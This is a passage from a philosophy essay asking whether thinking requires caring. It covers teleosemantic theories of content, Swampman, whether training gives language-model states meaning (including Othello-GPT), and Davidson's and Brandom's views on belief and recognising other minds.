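Desire is more plausibly part of what makes Cassie's states beliefs. Rapaport uses an exclamation mark to show which nodes represent things she believes, but the mark matters only because of how the program uses those nodes. The program draws conclusions from them, but that isn't enough to make them beliefs, since a detective can also draw conclusions from something he only supposes, such as that the butler did it. In the full version of the system, Cassie can also revise her beliefs and make plans. If planning is what distinguishes a belief from a supposition, she needs goals. If revising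 the belief in light of new evidence is enough, as it seemed to be for the Watchers, she could believe things without wanting anything.

Ryan Simonelli applies inferentialism to current AI in *Sapience Without Sentience* (2026). He argues that having a concept means mastering the inferential role of a word, and that a system could in principle acquire this mastery by training on language alone. He takes the distinction in his title from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who uses "sapience" for conceptual understanding. All familiar sapient beings are also sentient, but Simonelli thinks an AI system could be sapient without being sentient. Whether language models also have desires is a separate question.

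His argument depends on what mastery involves. The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that a thinker who infers a conclusion must take the premises to support it. That might seem to require a thinker who cares about good reasons. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) discusses a less demanding view, from Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, on which basic inferences need not be conscious or reflective. People seem to make such inferences all the time. A man who hears his neighbour's car start at eight o'clock may assume, without thinking about it, that she has gone to work.

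Brandom himself requires more than producing good inferences. As *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) explains, he thinks that to assert something is to take on a commitment, and that speakers keep track of one another's commitments and hold one another to them. But a speaker can have such a commitment without caring about it, just as a man can owe his brother fifty pounds without caring about the debt, provided that other people treat him as owing it. Brandom's requirement would make understanding depend on a social practice, and some people would have to care enough to keep that practice going, but it is not obvious that every speaker would have to.

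Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, think that words need a speaker's intentions to have literal meaning, and they reject the idea that conceptual roles can replace those intentions. Even if they are right, a being with no feelings and no lasting commitments might have such intentions. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Understanding without Consciousness*, deny that understanding entails conscious experience.

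### Caring in name only

Many people will feel, as Helm does about the chess computer, that a functional desire is not really caring. The computer isn't upset when it loses its queen, and its desire to win disappears when the game ends, so calling that desire "concern" seems to be a play on words.

A functionalist can agree with the objection that a desire is not enough for caring. Often it isn't enough even in a person. Someone waiting for a train may want to know how a stranger's phone call ends and forget about it as soon as the train comes. If belief needs only desires like this, it doesn't need caring, so the objection, if it is right, counts against the view that thought requires caring.

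Someone who holds that view must also argue that a being with merely functional desires has merely functional beliefs, which are beliefs in name only. Searle would agree, but his objection to programs applies whether or not they include caring. A defender of the view still needs an argument that adding caring would make functional beliefs real, and the chess computer example doesn't provide one.

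The functionalist may also say that caring is itself a functional state, only a more complicated one. A system that cared about its queen would watch over it, give up other pieces for it, remember losing it in later games and play more cautiously afterwards. Critics will reply that the system could do all this without feeling anything. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that philosophers disagree about whether feeling is part of desire. Strawson thinks it is, which is why his Watchers can want sun without being disposed to do anything about it. Stalnaker and Michael Smith define desire without mentioning feeling.

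Dietrich (1990) argues in *Computationalism* that if human cognition is computation, humans have no special property that computers lack and that connects their thoughts to the world. They also have no special power of will that makes their decisions more than the outcome of a procedure. This gives the functionalist a further reply, because the same reasoning would apply to desire. If Joan's wish to stay dry is a computational state, nobody can dismiss a machine's desires as mere computation without dismissing hers too. So the objection and computationalism can't both be right, but Joan's evident dislike of getting wet might be a reason to doubt computationalism.

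Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider a related worry, that a non-sentient system would be unmoved by everything, so even the things it pursued could not be good for it. They reply that what matters may be whether a goal fits the system's other values, whatever it feels. They add that it would be paternalistic to tell a being that can state and revise its own ends that those ends are not good for it. The point about fit is reasonable, since people often judge their goals that way. The charge of paternalism is less convincing, because paternalism requires a point of view to override, and the critic doubts that the system has one.

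## Can natural selection or training supply meaning without any concern?

Defenders of teleosemantics think that natural selection set standards for hearts and eyes long before any creature cared about anything, and that the standards for beliefs have the same kind of origin. Some philosophers now make a similar claim about the training of AI systems.

### What hearts are for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. The noise is useful to doctors, but only the pumping is the heart's function. The usual explanation is that people have hearts today because past hearts pumped blood, whereas the noise made no difference to who survived. In 1991 Karen Neander turned this idea into a definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Roughly, a part's proper function is to do what earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors spread their genes, and so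 led natural selection to favour the genes for that type of part. Helping relatives to breed counts too, because relatives share genes.

A damaged pineal gland still has its function on this definition, but a trait can lose a function as a species evolves. Penguins' flippers evolved from wings, yet nobody considers a penguin's inability to fly a malfunction, so some philosophers define function by recent selection only.

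Many beliefs, such as Joan's belief that the number 12 bus is late, are too new for natural selection to have favoured them. Ruth Millikan, who developed the most influential version of teleosemantics, answers in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) that some things derive their functions from the functions of the devices that produce them. An octopus may take on a pattern that no octopus has had before, but selection favoured its skin mechanisms for providing camouflage, so the new pattern has the function of hiding the octopus where it is now. In the same way, Joan's belief could get its function from the mechanisms that formed it. Many defenders of teleosemantics also count learning as a kind of selection, since it keeps some responses and eliminates others.

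How this works is much easier to see for buses than for prime numbers or democracy. Nobody has yet fully explained such concepts, but rival theories of content have the same problem.

### The frog and the pellet

A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which are usually insects. If someone flicks a lead pellet past it, the frog snaps at that too. Whether the frog has made a mistake depends on what the signal in its brain means.

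Millikan distinguishes the system that produces a signal, here the frog's visual system, from the system that uses it, here the mechanism that controls the tongue. Her rule for finding out what the signal means has three steps:

1. Find the function of the mechanism that uses the signal. The tongue mechanism's function is to get food into the frog.
2. Look at the past occasions on which the mechanism performed this function and so helped frogs to survive and breed.
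3. Ask what the signal had to correspond to on those occasions for snapping to succeed. That condition is what the signal means.

Snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when food was in front of them. So the signal that triggers snapping means that there is frog food here, and it is false when a pellet sets it off. This rule for assigning meaning doesn't require signals to be true most of the time. A mouse's alarm signal can mean that an owl is nearby even if it is usually false, provided that owls came often enough in the past for running away to help the mouse's ancestors survive.

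Neander thinks the content of the frog's signal depends instead on what selection favoured the visual system for responding to. The frog's eye can't detect nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that frogs never had. The visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, so the signal means that one of those is present. The pellet is small, dark and moving, so the signal is true and the frog is just unlucky. Frogs can still make mistakes on this account. For example, a frog with damage to part of its brain may try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own leg.

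Light from the insect also causes the signal, so Neander has to explain why the signal isn't about the light. She answers that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the insect, not the other way round.

Paul Pietroski illustrates this dispute with an imaginary case. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation lets some of them see red, which they enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb a hill to look at the sunrise, and so they escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it helps them escape. By Millikan's rule, the state that sends them uphill means that a place has few snorf in it. But the kimu may never have seen a snorf, and they would walk into a crowd of snorf to look at a red flag. Millikan accepts this result, pointing out that creatures must be able to represent properties they can't detect directly,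 such as being nutritious. On Neander's account the state means red, which fits the kimu's behaviour much better.

The kimu enjoy red, but they benefit from the absence of snorf. Neander's answer, that their state represents red, happens to match what they enjoy, but she gives it because red causes the state and selection favoured that response. She would give the same answer for a kimu that climbed the hill without pleasure.

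David Papineau gives desire a larger role. He holds that the content of a desire is the effect that selection favoured it for producing. The content of a belief is then the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires it works with. If a man wants food and a belief leads him to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. This resembles Stalnaker's view that belief and desire depend on each other, but Papineau starts with desire, whose content is settled by its history. Critics object that people can want sunny weather, though wanting it has never produced any. Papineau could reply that people build such desires out of concepts that are more useful elsewhere.

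For Fred Dretske, a state indicates a condition if it reliably occurs with that condition, and it represents whatever it has the function of indicating. His best-known example is a marine bacterium with internal magnets, which pull it towards magnetic north and so down into mud with little oxygen, where it thrives. A bar magnet held above the bacterium can draw it up to its death. This is a natural mistake only if the magnets have the function of indicating mud with little oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are working perfectly. Dretske at first concluded that only creatures that can learn new ways of detecting the same thing have states with a definite content. He later seems to have dropped this as a general requirement.

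### Success that does the creature no good

In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) argues that the content of a monkey's alarm call depends on when the listeners' response would be appropriate to their survival. This seems to make content depend on the creature's good. A defender of concern could therefore argue that selection favours only what is good for creatures, so their good already sets the standard for content.

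Natural selection can favour something that does its bearer no good. A fruit fly normally passes each of its two copies of a chromosome to about half its offspring. Some males carry a version called Segregation Distorter, which disables most of the sperm carrying the other copy. Nearly all of their offspring then inherit the distorter, but these males have far fewer working sperm and may be less fertile. The distorter became common because it disables competing sperm, which doesn't help the fly.

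Neander's definition excludes this case, because it requires a contribution to the ancestors' success in spreading their genes as a whole. But behaviour can meet this requirement and still kill the animal, so the requirement concedes less to the defender of concern than it seems to. When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, her barbed sting usually stays in its skin and tears out part of her abdomen, and she dies. Selection favoured stinging because it protects the nest, where her relatives breed. If her nervous system signals an intruder and there is one, the signal is true and stinging succeeds by the standard that selection set, even if she dies.

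An enactivist could say that the colony has a good of its own and that the sting serves it. That is plausible for bees, but the enactivist then concedes that a state in an individual's brain can meet its standard while harming that individual, and can claim in general only that somebody or something benefits. Even that is a doubtful explanation of what the signal means now, because selection depends on what happened to ancestors. People's taste for sugar may have the function of leading them to ripe fruit, whether or not it does them any good in a supermarket.

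Caring plays no part in these explanations. Frogs that snapped at food left more descendants than frogs that didn't, and this would have happened even if no frog had ever minded being hungry. If teleosemantics is correct, caring is not required for the simplest kind of aboutness. It is less clear whether having a good of one's own is required. Everything natural selection has shaped is alive or belongs to something alive, so frogs have a good. But Millikan and Neander can explain the frog's signal without mentioning that good.

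Some philosophers of biology, including Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno, bring the creature's good back into the explanation of function. On their organisational accounts, a heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helps maintain a body that in turn maintains the heart. Only a system that keeps itself going can have parts with such functions, so functions depend on something that can fare well or badly. One attraction of these accounts is that they let people identify a function without knowing about evolution, as the anatomist William Harvey did when he worked out what hearts were for in 1628, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory.

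Pacific salmon are an awkward case for these organisational accounts, because they die after spawning and their reproductive organs do nothing to keep them alive. Defenders can reply that these organs maintain the lineage, but then they are no longer talking about the good of the individual fish. Gualtiero Piccinini, whose account is closely related, defines functions as regular contributions to an organism's biological goals, which he says include survival, development, reproduction and helping others, especially relatives. These are the right goals, but it is hard to explain why they belong on one list without mentioning natural selection. Even if an organisational account is correct, it requires only that creatures have a good, as geraniums do, not that they care about it.

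Tyler Burge objects instead that teleosemantics implies that representation is almost everywhere. Millikan's version arguably implies that every living thing has states that represent something. Burge thinks that describing bacteria and plants this way explains nothing about them. Peter Schulte replies that defenders of teleosemantics can exclude the simplest organisms by adding Burge's own test, perceptual constancy. That seems sensible, and it doesn't make concern a requirement for representation. But the frog example doesn't refute someone who thinks that caring is necessary for beliefs but not for a frog's signals.

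### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in what sounds like English, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles. Davidson concluded that Swampman could not recognise these friends, because it had never met them.

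Davidson's reasons came from his own theory, which gives a role to history but not to selection. Standard teleosemantics goes further, implying that none of Swampman's states are about anything, because no part of him has a selected function. If someone told him that Davidson's wife was ill, he would turn pale and rush to the hospital. But worrying about someone is an intentional state, so a defender of teleosemantics has to deny that Swampman worries about her or has any beliefs about her.

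Most people find it very hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts. If they are right, aboutness doesn't need a history of selection. But that wouldn't show that aboutness needs concern, because Swampman shares the whole organisation of Davidson's brain and not just his apparent concerns. To separate the two, we can imagine that the lightning makes a replica of the monk who had seen the black clouds but had no preferences. Anyone who thinks that Swampman has thoughts will probably think that this replica expects rain, as the original did. So the intuition supports functionalism more than a requirement of concern.

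The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. One is that people habitually infer functions from intricate design. This inference is normally safe, because in nature an eye is never the product of pure chance, but it fails for Swampman. The habit may also explain why people credit him with thoughts. This reply is less persuasive if Swampman is conscious. If he sees red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that is already a state about something. Dretske answers that consciousness also depends on more than a being's present physical state. Neander and Papineau hold instead that a being could be conscious without having any intentional states.

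Millikan and Neander also compare intentionality with water. In 1700 it was natural to think that there could be water that wasn't H2O, but there couldn't, because water is H2O. Similarly, if thoughts are by nature states with a certain history, a Swampman with thoughts is impossible, however easy he is to imagine. The argument is coherent, but chemists had strong independent evidence that water is H2O. The evidence for teleosemantics is mainly that it explains error better than its rivals, and some of those rivals don't appeal to history.

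Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a theory of what thoughts are in the actual world, so the mere possibility of a thinking Swampman doesn't matter. Schulte objects that if thought without selection is even possible, having the right history can't be what constitutes thought. A defender of the concern requirement could likewise claim only that all actual thinkers care about something, but few people would deny that.

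### What symbols mean to a machine

Dretske was sceptical about the computers of his time. In *Machines and the Mental* (1985), he argued that a machine's symbols have to mean something to the machine, not just to the people who use it. When a shopkeeper types "7 + 5" into a calculator, the symbols may stand for pounds or for boxes of eggs. The calculator goes through the same steps either way, so what the symbols stand for makes no difference to what it does.

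For a state to "mean something to the machine", Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) requires that what the state indicates help explain why it came to control behaviour. This is not a demand for caring. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch. The strip operates the switch because it indicates the temperature, but only in the sense that an engineer knew this and connected it for that reason. A blue jay that eats a monarch butterfly and vomits afterwards refuses both monarchs and other butterflies that look like them. The sight of orange and black wings now controls the bird's behaviour because, in its own past, those wings went with food that made it vomit, and not because an engineer made the connection.

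Although the jay presumably felt ill, Dretske's explanation of its learning requires only that the outcome changed the connections in its brain, not that the bird minded. A machine whose connections changed in response to a numerical score could meet that condition without feeling anything. His argument therefore counts against attributing meaning to calculators and thermostats, but not to machines that learn.

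### The next word or the truth?

Language models learn by a process that resembles selection. During the main stage of training, a model receives a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token more probable. Over many adjustments, settings that help the model predict text persist and others disappear.

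In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that training can give a model's internal states original intentionality. The abstract of the 2026 version states two conditions taken from teleosemantics: the states must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying it.

They think the first condition is fairly easy to meet. A model has no direct contact with uranium, but people who have studied uranium wrote some of the text it learned from. Most people are in much the same position, since they can think about enriched uranium after only reading or hearing about it. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) gives a different historical account, in which words may refer because of how people have used them, without any selection inside the model.

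The second condition is harder to meet, because training seems to select only for predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that predicting text may be the immediate function of a state while tracking the world is its ultimate function. Their clearest example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Each move in Othello must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change colour. The records listed the moves but not which player held which square. Even so, the model developed internal states that encode whether each square is empty, "mine" or "yours". When researchers changed one of these states from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board.

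Under Millikan's rule, the state for a square means that the square is the opponent's, because relying on that state led to good predictions when the square really was the opponent's. If the state is wrong, the model may predict an illegal move. Training selected for predicting the next move, and therefore also for tracking the board, much as selection for frogs that caught food favoured eyes that detect small moving things.

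Ordinary text contains falsehoods as well as truths. A model that predicts "Paris" after "The capital of France is" succeeds because people write this, and they write it because it is true. But many people also write that swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years, which is false. A state that helps the model complete that sentence succeeds because of what people say about gum, not what gum does. By Millikan's rule, it would be about a popular belief. So even if next-word training can select for truth about the world, it does so only where the truth explains what people write. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves limit this argument to certain domains.

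They rely more on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model into a useful assistant. At this stage people compare the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. These raters look for accuracy, among other things, so states that help the model give true answers tend to persist. But a rater who believes the story about chewing gum will reward the model for repeating it. Strictly, training selects for approval, which depends on the truth only as far as the raters know it. Developers can reduce this gap by having raters look things up, and sometimes they can replace the raters with a direct check, such as running tests on a computer program the model has written.

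Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too marginal a procedure to determine whether a model has intentionality, since it isn't the main reason models are so impressive. But a state's function needn't depend on how much training produced it. If fine-tuning kept a state because it tracked whether answers were true, tracking truth could become that state's function, even though most of the model's abilities came from earlier training.

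In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) raises an objection more closely related to concern. He thinks that an organism's contact with the world is "concern-laden", and that teleosemantics became credible by explaining functions such as feeding and fleeing. A language model's history selects for adequate language, and in his view the model derives its connection with the world from human raters.

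This is partly right, because the raters and developers do care whether answers are true, and such training would not exist without them. But setting a standard for a system is different from giving its states meaning. A fuel gauge represents the level of petrol because somebody built it and reads it for that purpose. Nobody designed the states in Othello-GPT that track the board, and they were already guiding its predictions before researchers found them. Any function they have comes from what they did during training, not from how anyone interprets them. Human concern helps explain how such states arose, so it is at most a causal condition of their being about anything.

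Identical copies raise a problem like Swampman's. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, imagines a model so good at dialogue that fine-tuning leaves every parameter unchanged. If only fine-tuned models can refer to things, the model refers after fine-tuning but an identical copy from before does not, and people could keep copying both versions indefinitely. Søgaard finds this absurd. Coelho Mollo and Millière can avoid some of the absurdity, since they think the earlier training may already have been enough for reference. But they still hold that reference depends on a model's history. If an untrained model happened by chance to have the same parameters as a trained one, they would say that its states were about nothing, even though both models would give the same answers.

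Søgaard also points out that "proper function" is ambiguous for language models. An algorithm trains them to predict the next word, but developers also keep and build on the models that are useful, much as a dog breeder may keep the puppies that are best at finding birds without knowing what in their brains makes them good at it. The meaning of an internal state may therefore depend on whether we derive its function from selection for word prediction or from selection for usefulness, and nothing in teleosemantics guarantees that one of these is correct.

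Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that any of this would make a model understand language or have a mind. In a later post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they say that a model's states may track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but match no human concept. If so, raters who cared only about getting true answers might have produced states about something none of them had thought of.

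## Must a thinker recognise other minds in order to think at all?

If teleosemantics is right, a frog that had never met another frog could still have a signal that meant food. Donald Davidson thought beliefs were different. He held that a thinker must have communicated with somebody else to have any beliefs, and so must recognise that somebody else has thoughts.

### From belief to language

Davidson's 1982 essay "Rational Animals", reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), discusses a story from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this and barks up at the oak. Malcolm says the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

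The oak happens to be the oldest tree in sight, and Davidson asks whether the dog also thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. A person could easily believe one of these things without the other, but nobody knows how to tell them apart in a dog. It is also unclear whether the dog can think of anything as a tree, since that seems to require many other beliefs, such as that trees grow and need water. Davidson admitted that these points suggest only that there can't be much thought without language. His main argument, which Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, quotes and examines, has three premises:

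1. All propositional attitudes, such as hopes, fears and intentions, require a background of beliefs.
2. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have language.

Davidson holds that a creature without language has no beliefs, hopes or fears. He also holds that having a language includes being able to interpret other speakers, so every thinker must be able to recognise other thinkers.

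The first premise is the least controversial. Joan can't fear that the fox will get her hens unless she believes she has hens and that foxes eat them. To support the second, Davidson imagines believing there is a coin in his pocket and being surprised to find none. He thinks this surprise involves realising his earlier belief was false, which requires the idea that things are a certain way whatever he believes. He calls this idea the concept of objective truth, and holds that anyone with the concept of belief must have it.

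Davidson supports the third premise by pointing out that people who talk to each other have to think of themselves as sharing a world that each can be right or wrong about. Communication is therefore enough to give them the concept of objective truth. But the argument also requires that communication be the only way to get that concept, and Davidson admits, in a passage Couto (2022) quotes, that he does not know how to show this.

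### Robinson, Friday and the banana

Davidson offers an analogy rather than a proof. A man bolted to the ground could see the direction of a tree but could not work out how far away it was. If he could walk, he could look at the tree from two places, measure the distance between them and the angle to the tree from each, and calculate its distance. Surveyors call this triangulation. Davidson thinks people get the idea of an objective world from another sort of triangulation, which takes two creatures.

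Montminy (2003), in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, describes a Robinson Crusoe who has always lived alone and says "banana" when he sees one. When Friday arrives, each man notices that the other reacts to bananas much as he does. Davidson uses this triangle of two people and a shared object for two purposes.

One role of a second person, Friday, is to settle what Robinson's thought is about. Robinson's word is the last step in a chain of causes that includes the banana, the light it reflects and the pattern of stimulation at his eyes. While he is alone, Davidson argues, nothing he does shows that he is responding to the banana rather than to the stimulation. Friday's response has its own chain, with different light and different eyes. The two chains meet at the banana, so both men are thinking about it.

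Friday's other role is to help Robinson understand that he can be right or wrong. Suppose Robinson sees a yellow leaf at dusk and says "banana", and Friday, who is closer, shakes his head. If Robinson had been alone, he would have reacted to the leaf as he reacts to bananas, and nothing would have distinguished a mistake from a use of "banana" that also covers yellow leaves. Friday's different response lets Robinson see that how things look to him may not be how they are.

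Davidson thinks two creatures must communicate for either to have the idea of a mistake. A second creature's presence is not enough, since two gulls can react differently to a leaf without either having that idea. Agreement is not enough either, since Robinson and Friday might both take the leaf for a banana. *Externalisms* points out that it is hard to see how two people's going on in the same way could create a distinction between following a rule and just going on.

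### Three concepts of belief

In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies argues that the three premises look plausible together only because "concept of belief" changes meaning between the second and third. She distinguishes three possible meanings of the phrase.

In the most demanding sense, having the concept of belief requires being able to pass the false-belief task. Many psychologists think children can't do this until they are about four. But children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs. If they have beliefs without the concept, the second premise is false. Other psychologists think the standard task is too hard for reasons unrelated to belief, such as its reliance on language. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon used a test without words, and reported in 2005 that infants of 15 months seemed to expect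 an adult to act on a false belief. If that is right, children have the concept when they have very little language, and the third premise is false. Several later attempts to reproduce infant results of this kind have failed. Those failures don't help Davidson, because they leave the two-year-olds who already talk as counterexamples to his second premise.

In the least demanding sense, a creature has the concept of belief if it grasps that the world can differ from how it takes the world to be. Roskies thinks Davidson had this sense in mind, since Davidson treats surprise as the sign that a creature has the concept. In a 1992 experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-old infants watched a toy go behind a screen and then a second toy join it. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer when something violates their expectations.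 Roskies concludes that infants and monkeys can be surprised, and so have this modest concept without language.

That conclusion is slightly too strong. A man who reaches for a stair that isn't there lurches before he has thought about what he believed, and the infants may likewise have noticed that something was odd without noticing that they had been wrong. But this doesn't help Davidson much. Montminy points out that surprise could simply be a change of belief accompanied by a startle. In that case, having beliefs may well require the capacity for surprise, but surprise doesn't require a concept of belief. If surprise must instead include the thought "I was wrong", it is no longer plausible that every believer must be capable of it.

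Roskies also considers a meaning between these two, on which the concept requires attributing mental states to others but not necessarily understanding that those states can be false. Brian Hare and colleagues found in 2000 that low-ranking chimpanzees go for food when a dominant rival can't see it, which suggests that they keep track of what the rival sees. Roskies accepts that there was no compelling evidence of animals attributing beliefs in particular, so that ability may need language. But Davidson gives no argument that a creature must attribute beliefs to others before it can have any itself.

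### What Robinson can do alone

A person can also find a second point of view in his own past. In Ludwig's example, someone sees what he takes to be a man on a hillside, walks closer, and two minutes later sees a small withered tree. He can't keep all his beliefs, because men don't turn into trees. In Montminy's example, Robinson throws a stone into a pond, expecting it to sink as stones always have, but the pond has frozen and the stone bounces.

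A defender of Davidson could reply that Robinson has only had one reaction and then another, and that only someone who already has the concept of a mistake would call the second a correction. Ludwig agrees that changing one's mind doesn't require the concept of belief, but claims that such episodes give Robinson as much use for the concept as a conversation would. This seems right, because the same doubt applies to Friday. When Friday shakes his head, Robinson sees only a moving head unless he already takes Friday to have a view about the same leaf. Roskies similarly objects that Robinson must see Friday as part of an external world before Friday can help him form the idea of one.

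Even if triangulation matters, a thinker may only need to be capable of it. Suppose Robinson says "banana" on the morning before Friday lands, and again in front of another banana a week later. Davidson's view implies that only the later remark is about a banana, though Robinson may be looking at the fruit in the same way both times. Montminy sees no reason to accept this. An appropriately informed visitor could have worked out on the first morning what Robinson was reacting to. Similarly, a stone can be red before anyone has looked at it, provided normal observers would see it as red. Davidson believes thought requires a history, which is why he denies that Swampman has any thoughts. But Robinson has a long history with bananas, and it is unclear what a history with Friday would add. If the capacity is enough, someone could think without ever having recognised another mind.

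It is also doubtful whether Friday settles what the thought is about. Ludwig imagines two people who exclaim at the same moment while watching the news. Their responses share many causes, including the screen, the signal, the studio and the reported events. Davidson could pick the last cause they share before the causal chains separate. That works for the banana, but it would mean the viewers are thinking about the screen, when they may be thinking about an earthquake. Ludwig adds that interpreters solve the problem by relying on what they themselves find salient. This works well between human beings, but it assumes that the other creature finds the same things salient, and a thinker from another planet might not.

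Montminy goes further, arguing that someone could interpret "banana" as meaning stimulation that comes from a banana, "ripe" as meaning stimulation that comes from something ripe, and the rest of Robinson's vocabulary to match. Every sentence would be true in exactly the same circumstances as before, and the same reinterpretation would work on Friday's sentences. Montminy concludes that this ambiguity affects everybody, however much company they have had. Since it doesn't stop the rest of us from thinking, it can't show that the solitary Robinson has no thoughts.

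A definite answer can also come from other sources, such as Millikan's rule, which requires a history of selection but not a second creature looking at the banana.

### No thought, or no proof of thought?

Couto thinks critics have misread Davidson. On her reading, he never denied that animals without language think, and argued only that nobody could confirm that they do. When he discussed monkeys that give danger cries, he said he was not arguing that they lacked intentions or beliefs. He also pointed out that an observer who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might find it useful to suppose, falsely, that one wanted to destroy an aeroplane. By the same reasoning, our ability to predict what Malcolm's dog will do by attributing beliefs to it doesn't prove that it has them.

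If Couto is right, Davidson's argument is only about what evidence we can have of thought, not about what thinking requires. Her reading explains his many hedges, but it fits badly with other things he wrote. "Rational Animals" states the thesis that "a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language", and his 2001 introduction describes understanding a second person as necessary for having thoughts. Couto also raises a difficulty for her own reading. Davidson believed that evidence always leaves several interpretations open, even for people who talk, so doubts based on this would extend to everyone. She replies that he was concerned with what we need to interpret a creature, not with what is in its head, and she accepts that some readers will be unconvinced.

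Davidson's view of belief makes the two readings hard to separate. Jonathan Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that Davidson treated beliefs as something interpreters construct to make sense of what people say and do. If that is all beliefs are, a belief that no interpreter could identify is hardly a belief. Ellis finds little support for this starting point in Davidson's work that doesn't already assume it. Someone who takes beliefs to be inner states with a certain causal role can say that the dog has them, even if no English sentence captures exactly what it believes.

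### Keeping score

Brandom also makes conceptual thought depend on other people, but he relies on commitments where Davidson relied on causes. In *Making It Explicit* (1994) he compares someone who reports that a thing is red with a parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things. The parrot may be just as reliable, but in his view it lacks the concept because it doesn't treat "red" as ruling out "green" or as a reason to say "coloured". A speaker who calls something red is committed to such consequences, and he thinks other speakers keep score of these commitments.

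Brandom explains the difference between how things are and how somebody takes them to be by describing how all speakers, from their own positions, keep track of other people's commitments alongside their own. Suppose Joan says that there is a cat by the fence, but her lodger can see that it is a fox. He records that she is committed to its being a cat, and he commits himself to its being a fox. He can then combine the two and say that Joan has taken that fox for a cat.

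This gives a better account of Ludwig's television viewers, because they can say that they were exclaiming at the earthquake and others can hold them to it. It also means that the solitary Robinson, who can tell bananas from leaves, has no concepts. He might try to keep score on himself, say by scratching "stones sink" on a tree and crossing it out after seeing a stone bounce off the frozen pond. Brandom would probably object, as Helm did to Haugeland, that Robinson can cancel such commitments whenever he likes. But Robinson can't change the fact that the stone bounced, even if he refuses to cross anything out.

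Brandom's account may also be circular, because keeping score already seems to involve thoughts about what other people are committed to. Brandom answers that people keep score in practice before they can describe what they are doing, for example by refusing to listen to a man who keeps crying wolf. This makes his account less circular, but it also makes the earliest scorekeeping look more like the skills of social animals.

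### Seeing a person and responding to one

Neither philosopher requires a thinker to be kind to other minds. Davidson's principle of charity requires an interpreter only to assume that the speaker is largely rational and mostly right about what is in front of him. A codebreaker makes the same assumption about a captain whose submarine she hopes to sink. Similarly, a barrister cross-examining a hostile witness keeps careful score of what the witness says. Davidson also kept the moral question separate, remarking in a footnote that he saw no reason to be less kind to creatures without thoughts.

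Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested a closer connection between recognising minds and responding to them. In the *Philosophical Investigations* he wrote of a friend, "My attitude towards him is an attitude towards a soul", and denied holding the opinion that the friend had one. Techio's *Seeing Souls* connects this remark with several other passages. In one, Wittgenstein asks us to imagine a stone having sensations, which seems absurd, and then to look at a wriggling fly, which suddenly seems able to feel pain. In another, he asks us to tell ourselves that the children we see in the street are mere automata, and predicts that the words will lose their meaning or give us an uncanny feeling.

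On Techio's reading, taking someone to be a human being is more basic than any particular belief about him. We can wonder whether a man on the ground is hurt or only pretending because we already see him as someone who could be either. This attitude shows in how we treat him, for example whether we lower our voices or ask him what happened.

The American philosopher Stanley Cavell developed this thought with his notion of acknowledgment. If Joan knows that her lodger is in pain, she has learned a fact, but his pain also calls for a response from her. For Cavell, she responds whether she comforts him or leaves the room. Not knowing about the pain could be simple ignorance, but failing to acknowledge it has to involve something more definite, such as callousness or exhaustion. In *The Claim of Reason* (1979) he discusses slaveholders who said that slaves were not fully human. Their conduct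 showed that they knew otherwise, because they took trouble to convert slaves to Christianity or to keep them from hearing of it, which people do not do with animals.

Recognising minds doesn't require sympathy. An interrogator could always tell what a prisoner believes and fears, yet feel nothing for him. Despite the apparent conflict, her case is compatible with Wittgenstein's and Cavell's views, because she still responds to the prisoner as someone with a mind when she questions him, lies to him and waits for him to lose hope. What he thinks also matters to her, at least until she gets what she wants, so she has concern for other minds in the thin sense in which a con artist has it. Cavell could describe her coldness as a refusal to acknowledge the prisoner's fear. But if refusals count as responses, the claim that seeing a mind means responding to it no longer implies that anyone has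 to care.

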